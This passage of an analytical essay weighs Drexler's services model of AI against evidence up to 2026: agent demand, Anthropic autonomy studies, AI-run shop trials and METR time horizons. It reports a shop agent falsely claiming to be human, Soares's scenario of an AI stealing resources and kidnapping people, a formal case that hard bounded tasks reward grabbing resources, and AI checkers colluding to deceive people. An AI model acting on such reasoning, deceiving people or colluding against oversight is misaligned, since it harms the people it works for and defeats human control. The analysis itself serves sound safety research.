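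The defender is right about self-modification. Section 1.4 of the report denies a natural role in AI research only to general-purpose agents that are also "self-transforming", and Claude does not alter itself. In Section 3.5, Drexler accepts the term "self modification" where a system's new code automatically replaces the old and where it makes sense to count that process as part of the system. At Anthropic the replacement is not automatic, because people still choose the research problems and supervise the work. This protection would disappear at AL5. If Claude chose the changes, trained its successor and deployed it, Drexler could still say that each model was a fixed product of a development process. But that process would consist almost entirely of Claude, so his distinction would provide little of the safety he wanted from it.

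Drexler's claim that AI would improve through automated research, with no self-modifying agent, *held in a changed form*. Many instances of a general agent, each working on its own task, took the place of the specialized tools he predicted. The improvement still comes from gradually automating ordinary research, and the models in use stay fixed. This result favors Drexler over the older picture of a single program that rewrites itself, but hardly over Shah and Ngo. Drexler's argument that AI research could do without general agents failed.

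## Whether there was reason to build general agents

By 2026 general agents were doing research that Drexler had expected specialized tools to do, so developers clearly found them useful. Whether this contradicts Section 12 of his report, titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", depends on what these agents offer that services could not.

### Drexler's case

Drexler argued that people value an AI system for what it does, such as caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and that services can deliver any such result. Since one of the services develops new services, together they could also meet needs that no existing service covers. Building an AGI agent would take conceptual breakthroughs that the services don't need, and it would bring the dangers of a system with its own goals, without giving customers anything the services couldn't. Drexler granted that curiosity and old ambitions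 would lead some people to build one anyway, but he thought military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare gave no reason to do so.

In section 28, Drexler applied the argument to cancer research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had asked what a superintelligent system might do if told to cure cancer, and his examples included stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler saw no reason for developers to give one system the whole job. Developing techniques, running experiments, modeling cells and allocating money are different kinds of work, and the law requires human oversight of several of them.

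The argument works best for needs that somebody has already put into words. In a comment on Barnett's 2023 post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader asked who would do the "business development", meaning finding out what AI could usefully do and arranging for it to happen. In Drexler's original model, every business did this for itself and bought the tools it needed. The commenter thought that once one general model can do most jobs, its developer could take over this work, customers could keep doing it, or the model could do it. Drexler had partly addressed this, since his development services also work from inferred preferences and experience in use. Still, a system that finds work as well as doing it offers something that a service waiting for requests does not.

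The debate conflates three products. An *agent on request*, which Drexler counted among the services, carries out a task a person gives it, then stops. A *standing agent* has a lasting responsibility, such as running a shop at a profit, and decides for itself what needs doing. A *self-modifying agent* with its own goals is what Drexler called an AGI agent.

Drexler gave up part of the argument in 2023. He wrote that so far the world seemed to be one of AI services, but that language models suggested general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought". He still believed that services reduced the value of AGI agents, but he thought such agents would probably be developed. In 2019 he had called them more difficult and riskier to build than services, and no more useful. If agents are no longer harder to build, a developer needs only a small gain to justify building one, and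 much of the risk falls on other people.

### Who decides on strategy

Competition might force people to hand over control to AI systems. Drexler accepted this for split-second decisions, but in section 27 he argued that strategy is different, because plans take effect over a long time, mistakes are more serious, and the criteria for success are often unclear. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options and let a person choose, by instinct if time is short. People can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear plans do. Leaders would therefore gain little by handing over the final choice, and Drexler expected them to keep it unless someone forced them out.

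Choosing by gut is the weak point, because someone who picks from a list in seconds, without being able to judge the options, keeps the authority to decide but loses much of the control. Whatever drew up the list has largely determined the outcome. Drexler saw a related danger in developers competing for demand. He thought the most appealing advice would sell best, and that its appeal would often make it harmful.

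### The case for systems that act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to build advanced AI as tools. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

Gwern's reply is partly economic. People want to be taken to their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. A person who has to approve each step also slows the process down. By Amdahl's law, if a supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's decision time, speeding up the program can never more than double the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From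 around 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

A small calculation helps to show where Gwern and Drexler really disagree. Let *p* be the probability that a step goes wrong, *c* the share of errors that a person would catch, *L* the loss from an error, and *w* the cost of the person's time. Checking the step is worthwhile if

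*p* × *c* × *L* > *w*.

Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 90% of errors. If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong, checking is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about $111. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, that threshold rises to about $1,111. As agents get better, people should therefore stop checking decisions with higher and higher stakes, as Gwern expected. Errors in the decisions Drexler wanted leaders to keep would cause enormous losses, so those would be the last decisions people stopped checking.

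Drexler's position fails if *c* falls to near zero, as it did in chess, where the human players eventually caught nothing and added mistakes of their own. But everyone agrees on what winning at chess means. A company's board choosing between faster growth and a safer product is partly deciding what the company is for, and better analysis can't fully replace that decision.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because the methods that select actions can also select computations. A network can choose which part of its input to look at, how long to work on a problem and which examples to learn from. For example, suppose a system has to find the cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1 that separates two classes. If it learns from random examples, the number it needs to get within ε of the cutoff is proportional to 1/ε. If it can choose each example, it can always test the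 middle of the remaining range, and the number is proportional to log(1/ε). For an ε of 0.001, it needs roughly 1,000 random examples or 10 chosen ones.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares only performance, leaving out the damage an agent may do while learning and the cost of supervising it.

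The general models only partly supported Gwern's argument. They got most of their breadth from predicting fixed text, which is how one would train a tool, and a participant in the later debate replied to Gwern that intelligence comes mostly from static prediction. Developers then added reinforcement learning, and the resulting models decide how long to reason, when to search and which tests to run, as Gwern had expected. But they make these choices within a task that somebody has set. Letting an agent choose its next computation makes it better at the task, though this is only a weak reason to let it choose the task.

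### An agent told to earn money

A commenter on Drexler's 2023 post thought the claim about value overlooked people who want more money and would greatly value an agent that earns it with little or no supervision. Services may do everything the productive economy needs, but the commenter thought the present economy also rewards people for capturing money without producing anything, and the owner may not care whether the agent makes money by producing something or by capturing it.

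A commenter on Barnett's post, arguing on Drexler's behalf, answered that everybody else can run the same agent. Suppose an opportunity is worth $1 million a year, and an agent to exploit it costs $1,000 a year to run. If ten people own such agents and share the opportunity equally, each makes $99,000. If a thousand do, each makes nothing and would earn more from an index fund. To earn more, an owner needs an advantage that the others lack, such as a well-built system for a particular trade. The commenter expected people to oversee an AI system of that kind.

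The participants saw exceptions. The profit remains if only a few agents compete or if they collude, and copies of one model might all be fooled by the same invented news story. One participant worried that criminals committing fraud might gain more from AI than banks do.

The answer also doesn't show that people would decline to buy the agent. Competition removes the extra profit from accounting software too, and firms still buy it because they would fall behind without it. Another commenter on Drexler's post applied this point to the military, arguing that a single agent that sees the whole situation can observe, decide and act faster than an organization with several stages of review, so each side wants one in case the other has one. Drexler wrote in the post that he knew of no persuasive argument for the superior value of powerful, unitary agents. Rivalry is the best candidate for such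 an argument, because it can make an agent worth having even if the agent adds nothing to the world's wealth.

### What people let agents do

The laboratories moved from selling chat to selling agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, attributes the move to demand, saying that users want agents and that making them is good business. The site accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligence, and is meant to persuade readers that AI is becoming more agentlike, but there is other evidence of demand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. People who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic benefits commercially from the impression these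 figures make, and they don't distinguish agents that act on request from standing agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people switch from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions.

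Most turns by Anthropic's agent are short, with a median of around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in use at the time, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since turn length is based on the agent's working time and METR's estimate on a person's, but Anthropic infers that people give its agent less autonomy than it could handle.

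Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls made by agents that other companies built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, including 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude rated each call on its own, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

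Standing agents appear in these data too. The calls rated most autonomous included regularly checking whether a computer system was working, monitoring email for urgent messages, and trading cryptocurrency for profit. The trading agents are close to what the commenter on Drexler's post had in mind, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The others run for a long time but have narrow jobs, so Drexler could comfortably call them services.

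Anthropic's June study examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it did most of the planning, compared with about eight where the user kept control of the details.

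Users who knew the subject succeeded more often with the agent. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the model rated the user a novice, and 28% to 33% of the time when it rated the user intermediate or higher, after Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work. This fits Drexler's remark that human oversight is a source of value in design work, because the purpose is to give people what they want.

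These decisions concern single pieces of work, so they aren't direct evidence of whether executives hand over company strategy. Anthropic also left out sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of the activity and are where standing agents would most likely be.

Drexler's claim *held* for agents on request. Customers wanted agents, gave them mostly bounded work and kept most of the planning. The agents are much more general than he expected, but that counts against his separate claim about specialized components. The trend favors Gwern's view, though. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

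### Agents that run shops

The most instructive trials of a continuously running agent with broad responsibilities have had the agent run a shop. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The instructions, which Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had to manage the stock and set prices, and it could take notes, search the web and talk to customers.

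The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that the model once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the shop had become profitable in a second phase, with newer models and better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that legal problems and manipulation by customers continued. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another Andon Labs machine into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

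In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco, Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them. It also interviewed job applicants, ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few workers for the weekend. Most of these details come from bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story, which put the early loss at about $13,000. Luna estimated that the store had to earn about $500 a day to break even; the rent is about $250 a day.

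In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the agent had lost track of a policy it had written and had to be reminded of it first. In September a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited the store, and Slashdot summed up the visit as no customers, nothing useful and fast losses. A café in Stockholm that Andon Labs gave another agent to run seems to have started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared about two weeks into the trial, when curiosity may still have been bringing people in.

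Few of the parties are neutral, since Anthropic sells the model and Andon Labs benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the store beyond marketing for the startup. Andon Labs' founders told Observer that they want to find out what the agent can handle and are not aiming for retail margins. The losses are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if someone had opened the shop to make a living.

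The trials also had no similar shop where the same model only gave advice and a person decided, which is the comparison needed to test Drexler's claim. If that shop earned as much, the agent's only advantage would be saving the manager's salary, which could be most of a small shop's profit. Drexler doesn't consider this saving in his section on strategy because he was writing about senior decision makers, whose pay is tiny compared with the value of what they decide about.

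Even Andon Labs, whose founders want to automate every part of an organization, kept some control. It legally employs the store's workers, and its staff settle personnel questions, such as the pay for a shift that Luna cancels. The founders also say they monitor every interaction.

For long-running agents with broad responsibilities, the claim is *unresolved*. People clearly want to try them, and one small shop went from loss to profit as the models and tools improved. But nobody has shown that such an agent does better than a person with a good AI adviser.

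### Agents that change themselves

The leading developers don't offer an agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals. Their customers get new abilities from new releases. Drexler predicted this, but it is weak evidence about how valuable such an agent would be, because customers have had no chance to choose one and developers may not yet know how to build one that works reliably.

Luna's forgotten policy suggests where demand for self-modification could come from. An agent that runs only on request doesn't need to keep what it learned after a task ends, because the next task starts afresh. A standing agent that manages a store for three years has to learn from its suppliers, its staff and its own mistakes. Drexler's separation of learning from use still holds if better notes are enough for that. But if the agent has to change its own parameters on the job, standing agents would make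 self-modification valuable, and his argument that fixed services cover every need would be wrong.

The claim is therefore also unresolved for self-modifying agents, though the evidence so far favors Drexler's view. His view about goals is better supported. A shop owner might pay for an agent that learns the trade, but has no obvious reason to pay for one whose goals differ from the owner's. Even Gwern's argument is for agents that do what their users want.

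## Whether general ability brings agency

Even if no customer would pay for a system with goals of its own, such goals could arrive uninvited as a by-product of making systems more capable. Drexler claimed that broad knowledge does not bring agency. The word "agency" covers at least three things:

- *Unaided work* means carrying out a long task without human help.
- *Persistence* means keeping hold of a goal over a long run of actions.
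- *Unassigned goals* are aims that nobody gave the system.

A system can work unaided, keep a goal over time, or have goals of its own without doing the other two. A thermostat keeps its goal for years but can't carry out even a short project. A program that translates a thousand letters overnight does a lot of unaided work, but it starts afresh with each letter, so it has no goal to keep from one to the next. A sales agent could work toward its owner's target for months without any aim of its own. The evidence about unassigned goals comes mostly from agents that misbehaved, and it doesn't address whether general models learned to work alone and keep to a goal.

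### Why Drexler expected knowledge without agency

Drexler's standard example was a translation system, which can know a great deal and still only translate. In section 21.8, he attributes this to training for a single task.

In section 7, Drexler considered a harder case, agents trained in simulated worlds with methods that researchers around 2018 called "curiosity" and "imagination". A curious agent seeks out unfamiliar situations, and an imaginative one tries out actions in its own learned model of the world before taking them. Many researchers thought that such open-ended learning conflicted with a world of bounded services. Drexler replied that it can give an agent human-like skills without human-like goals. He suspected that people expect the two to go together because, in humans, both come from competition to survive and from individual experience. Even if general learning did require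 an opaque agent with troublesome goals, he thought developers could use such an agent to build compact systems that keep its ability to learn but lack its goals.

He also warned that some human-like skills carry risks of their own. His example was the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships and making conversations last as long as possible. XiaoIce pursues these objectives over time, but its makers chose them.

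Drexler underestimated how easily knowledge can be separated from action, and this mistake helps his case. He wrote in section 7.3 that it would be surprising if a system could gain human-like knowledge of the world without learning from the world in a human-like way. Language models then gained a great deal of such knowledge from text alone. Drexler acknowledged this in 2023 and found it reassuring, because learning particular tasks in small steps seemed less hazardous to him than acquiring general knowledge and skills through extensive reinforcement learning.

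### From predicting text to acting

Developers then added the ability to act in several steps. They began with a network that only predicts text. Training adjusts its parameters to increase the sum

Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability the network gives to each word of the training text after seeing the words before it. To predict well, the network has to pick up facts, styles and patterns of reasoning, but nothing in the sum rewards reaching an outcome. If the text is a detective's notebook, the likely continuation pursues the culprit. If it is a letter of resignation, the likely continuation gives up. Any goal belongs to the writer or character in the text and changes when the text does.

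Drexler found this strange. In 2023 he wrote that language models show intelligence can emerge without goals, but that the models readily "role-play as (and hence become)" systems with goals. Depending on the prompt, they might pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest. In his experience, the version of GPT-4 not yet trained as an assistant quickly drifted away from any persona.

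A text predictor can translate or write code if the input makes the desired output the likely continuation, but it doesn't reliably treat a sentence as a request. Developers teach it to do so through instruction training, first on requests paired with good responses, then with reinforcement learning on raters' preferences. A user can then set a goal in a plain sentence, and the model works toward it for the length of one answer. Drexler thought such training helped keep models focused on their tasks, in a way he called "flawed, but bounded". The model still can't look anything up or find out whether its answer worked.

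A loop that feeds back the results of tools gives it both abilities, and it takes little code. Let *f* be the model, *s*ₜ the text so far, *a*ₜ the model's output and *r*ₜ the result when the scaffold runs that output as a command. Then

*a*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ) and *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *r*ₜ,

where the plus sign means adding text to the end. The model is still a function from text to text, the same type as Drexler's translator. But a translator in this loop would only translate whatever came back, because translating is all it learned. A general model has read countless accounts of people solving problems step by step, so after an error message its likely continuation is an attempt to fix the error. The translator's safety therefore came from its narrow training, and a text-to-text interface gives little protection without it.

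With the loop, a model could see the consequences of its actions and respond to them. In March 2023 a developer released Auto-GPT, a program that ran OpenAI's models in such a loop and let them write their own subtasks toward a goal the user typed in. It attracted enormous interest, but users found that it often repeated steps or lost track of what it had finished. The models' training had mostly scored single answers, so it gave them little practice at noticing mistakes made many steps earlier.

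Developers then applied reinforcement learning to whole runs of many actions. In its simplest form, each run changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) · Σ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

Here *R* is the run's final score, *b* is the average score, and π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to each action. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. Every action in a run becomes more likely if the run scores above average and less likely if it scores below. Over many runs, the changes roughly cancel out for actions that didn't affect the result. If runs in which an agent retests its code before finishing succeed more often, the model learns to retest.

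After this step, agents could recover from their own mistakes over many actions and keep going until a check passed. In section 18, Drexler stresses that the scores are signals for the training algorithm, and that the trained system does not seek them. The agent receives no scores when a customer uses it. It has only the habits that scored well in training, including persistence.

### METR's time horizons

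The best-known measure of unaided work is METR's time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks in its collection, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times each, in a scaffold that gives it tools. METR then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

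*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

The agent succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Suppose *h* is 12 hours. If β is 1, the agent succeeds on 92% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is three hours. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 45 minutes. (These slopes are invented.)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also tries to exclude work that splits into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another. The horizon is therefore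 a reasonable measure of unaided work but only an indirect measure of persistence, because an agent that loses sight of its goal gets the same failing score as one that writes bad code.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values from METR's chart in April 2026. METR added the last row of the table later.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
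| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Horizon estimates depend on the tasks and the fitting method. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which gave 3 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a part of the fitting that restrains extreme curves. The correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, so GPT-5's horizon is about three hours in Lee's list.

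The uncertainty is largest for the strongest models. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." Also, only five of the 31 long tasks in the larger set had measured human times. By February, METR (2026) considered even that set nearly saturated, and it has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The measurement for Mythos Preview therefore supports only a lower bound.

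William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the easier range.

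METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and allow automatic scoring. The people METR times know as little about the project as a new hire would, so they take longer than an experienced colleague. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasizes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which includes the absence of other agents to cooperate or compete with. Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake. Success on a task that lets an agent retry a failed program twenty times doesn't show that the agent could run a shop, where a single order of unsellable candles loses money.

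Results outside the benchmark support this caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes in their work are far shorter than METR's trend suggests, and that between June and October OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

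In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

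### The case that agency emerged

Agents could have become better at long tasks simply because the models became more capable in general. The loop supports this view, since a few lines of code let a text model do a small job by itself. Better scaffolds also can't explain most of the early growth in task length, because METR ran most models in the same simple scaffold for its original measurements, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

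A second argument is that an agent that makes fewer mistakes can complete longer tasks, even if nobody has trained it for long tasks. If one error spoils the result, an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong can complete about 69 steps half the time, and one that gets 0.1% wrong can complete about 693, ten times as many. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Greater reliability, at least, could come from general improvement.

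Scores on agent tasks also rise with scores on other benchmarks. Forecasters have extrapolated time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and this makes sense only if the two are related. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though with different absolute horizons. One would expect this pattern if a single general ability were behind all of them.

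However, two measures rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other, because almost every measure of AI has risen since 2023. The same few developers also increased computing, data and reinforcement learning at the same time. Naam also argues that extrapolations from the index greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI completes in practice.

The error calculation also allows for deliberate training to make agents more reliable. Part of an agent's reliability comes from catching its own mistakes, and reinforcement learning on whole runs trains this skill. An agent that learns to catch and repair 90% of its errors can handle tasks ten times as long without getting better at the individual steps.

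### The case that developers trained it in

GPT-4 already had very broad knowledge, as its results on medical exams showed, but it could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a person four minutes. The length of task that a model can complete about half the time, called its time horizon, grew roughly 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the best exam scores rose by only a few points. The comparison is rough, because exams can't measure further gains in knowledge once scores are nearly perfect, and because the exams tested medicine rather than programming. Still, it shows that a system can know an enormous amount and be able to do very little on its own.

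The timing also suggests a role for training. By Lee's rounded figures, horizons grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every six months. They then grew 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in this second period, but Fithian's refit suggests that the period also covered the harder part of the scale. The second rate is unreliable because Opus 4.6's horizon is uncertain. If that horizon were five hours, the lower end of its confidence interval, the doubling time would be almost five months.

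Much of the later effort went into training environments, each consisting of a task, the software in which to do it and a way to score the result. One might contain a program with a bug and hidden tests that pass only after the agent fixes it. Developers build these environments and also buy them from specialized suppliers, which suggests that broader knowledge alone does not enable agents to work unaided for longer.

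Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, described in 2025 how it taught its Kimi K2 model to use tools. Its researchers collected real tools and generated many artificial ones, then had models invent tasks, each with a list of criteria for success. Simulated users gave the tasks to agents, a simulator supplied the tools' responses, and a model acting as judge kept only the runs that met the criteria. The company trained Kimi K2 on these runs and also used reinforcement learning in real programming environments. Kimi K2 was already a large general model when this training began, so its broad knowledge gave it a base for learning to use tools but was not enough by itself.

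The strengths of 2026 agents fit this account. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning drove the gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. General models were trained on a great deal of philosophy, but they still fell short of people at judging philosophical arguments. If agency came with knowledge, agents should be good at every subject their training covered well, but they are strongest where developers had a reliable score to train on. A defender of emergence could reply that judging arguments tests taste more than agency, and that agency may still emerge with more general ability.

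The cleanest test would be to give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks, then measure them all on new tasks. METR's series compares finished products, which differ in size, data and training at once, so it can't separate their effects. The available evidence suggests that general ability provided the knowledge and made a few minutes of unaided work possible, and that deliberate training produced much of the increase from minutes to hours.

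In a 2019 discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report, one participant thought that generality and goal-directedness were probably separate properties, so a single general learning algorithm could replace the method inside each service without making the services more agent-like. Another mostly agreed, but predicted that if such an algorithm appeared, somebody would build an agent with it anyway because the economic benefits would be large. Developers did build agents, for roughly that reason.

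### Drexler's argument from complexity

In section 13, Drexler gives another reason to doubt that broad ability would come in the form of an agent. He argues that an agent able to do everything must contain the equivalent of a full range of services and the means to coordinate them. To improve itself, it would also need the equivalent of an automated research laboratory. He finds it hard to see what developers would gain by putting all of this inside one system.

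Text prediction avoided much of this difficulty. One training objective gave a single network the abilities of a translator, a programmer and a medical adviser, so nobody had to design the three separately and fit them together. This is why Drexler conceded in 2023 that language models had weakened his argument. A single system with broad abilities can also switch roles at a prompt, so making it act as an agent takes very little extra engineering. By 2023, complexity was a much lower practical barrier between general ability and agents.

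The argument about self-improvement held up better. General models did not come with a built-in research process, and as of 2026 AI research still consists of many separate jobs that people direct. Section 13 also argues that a single agent serving everyone would need one set of goals covering everything people want, while separate tasks need only limited goals that people can set one at a time. Language models do not weaken this argument. Companies that sell agents mostly have people set limited goals for each task, even though the same model does all the tasks.

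### Verdicts on unaided work and persistence

On unaided work, Drexler's claim that broad knowledge does not bring agency held in a changed form. Knowledge alone did not produce agents that could work for hours, but Drexler's version leaves out that it made this ability much easier to add, first through a loop and then through training. The revised claim is still recognizably his, since he always accepted that people could build agents from the abilities that services provide.

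This verdict depends on deliberate training remaining the main cause of agency. It would change to *failed* if models with no training on long tasks began to complete them merely because they were larger or had been trained on more text.

Persistence is harder to judge, because METR's scores don't isolate it and most turns by Anthropic's programming agent are too short to test it. A model with fixed parameters carries nothing from one call to the next, so its goal persists only in the text that the scaffold supplies each time. The agent can lose the goal if the scaffold drops or badly summarizes the relevant text, or if later messages outweigh the original instruction even though it is still there.

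The shop trials seem to include one failure of each kind. Luna forgot a policy, and employees talked the agent in Anthropic's office into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. These are a few publicized trials, and the office agent used a model from early 2025. Reinforcement learning and better memory have since improved persistence, but developers worked on both deliberately.

In section 6.4, Drexler wrote that computational systems do not necessarily, "or even by default", pursue outcomes beyond an immediate task. Text predictors do not, although they know far more than any system he was considering. Ngo expected the first strongly superhuman systems to pursue such outcomes, partly because humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are individuals with open-ended goals. No strongly superhuman system exists yet, so his forecast is untested. But the general models built so far did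 not become persistent simply by becoming more knowledgeable, so Drexler's claim held on this point.

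## Unintended goals and cooperation between copies

Knowledge alone did not give models unassigned goals, but training them to act might. Drexler's sixth claim is that systems working on bounded tasks need not seek power or collude. He argues for these two points separately, and each depends on its own conditions.

### Why a limited goal might not lead to power-seeking

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning, since it means that a very intelligent machine need not share human values. Drexler uses it as reassurance in section 19 of his report. If intelligence can serve any goal, he argues, developers can give even a superintelligent system a bounded task, and a system with such a task has no reason to seek survival or resources. He thought that essentially all practical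 tasks have such limits, including developing, checking and upgrading services.

Drexler still expected an economy of services to show the tendencies on Bostrom's list, because software that disrupts its own operation gets scrapped and systems that provide value acquire resources. He called these tendencies tropisms, a term for growth such as a plant's toward light, and warned against treating them as the will of a single agent.

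Ngo questioned the argument in a 2019 exchange with Shah, raising the case of a service that notices it could do its limited task better by seizing far more resources. If it didn't seize them, it wouldn't be maximizing its own goal, but if it did, it would seem unsafe. Shah replied that it would seize them, but he hoped a time limit would leave it no way to seize and use a lot of resources.

Let *p* be the system's chance of success by permitted means, *q* its chance if it first takes extra resources, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of taking them, including any penalty. Taking them pays if

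(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

A translator that already succeeds 99% of the time can raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point. If a task is impossible by permitted means, *p* is zero, and any chance of success by other means is a gain. The deadline matters only because it lowers *q*, and a more capable system can do more before the deadline. A limited but very hard task can therefore give a system a reason to grab resources.

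Drexler expected training to remove such behavior as wasted effort, but that depends on how runs are scored. If a run that breaks the rules earns full marks, training makes rule-breaking more likely.

### Why collusion should be fragile

Section 20 answers the objection that AI systems used to check each other might cooperate to deceive people. Drexler proposed having several different systems suggest answers and different critics look for faults, so that any one critic could expose a deception. Each system would be a fixed copy with no memory of earlier problems, and would receive only the information its task required.

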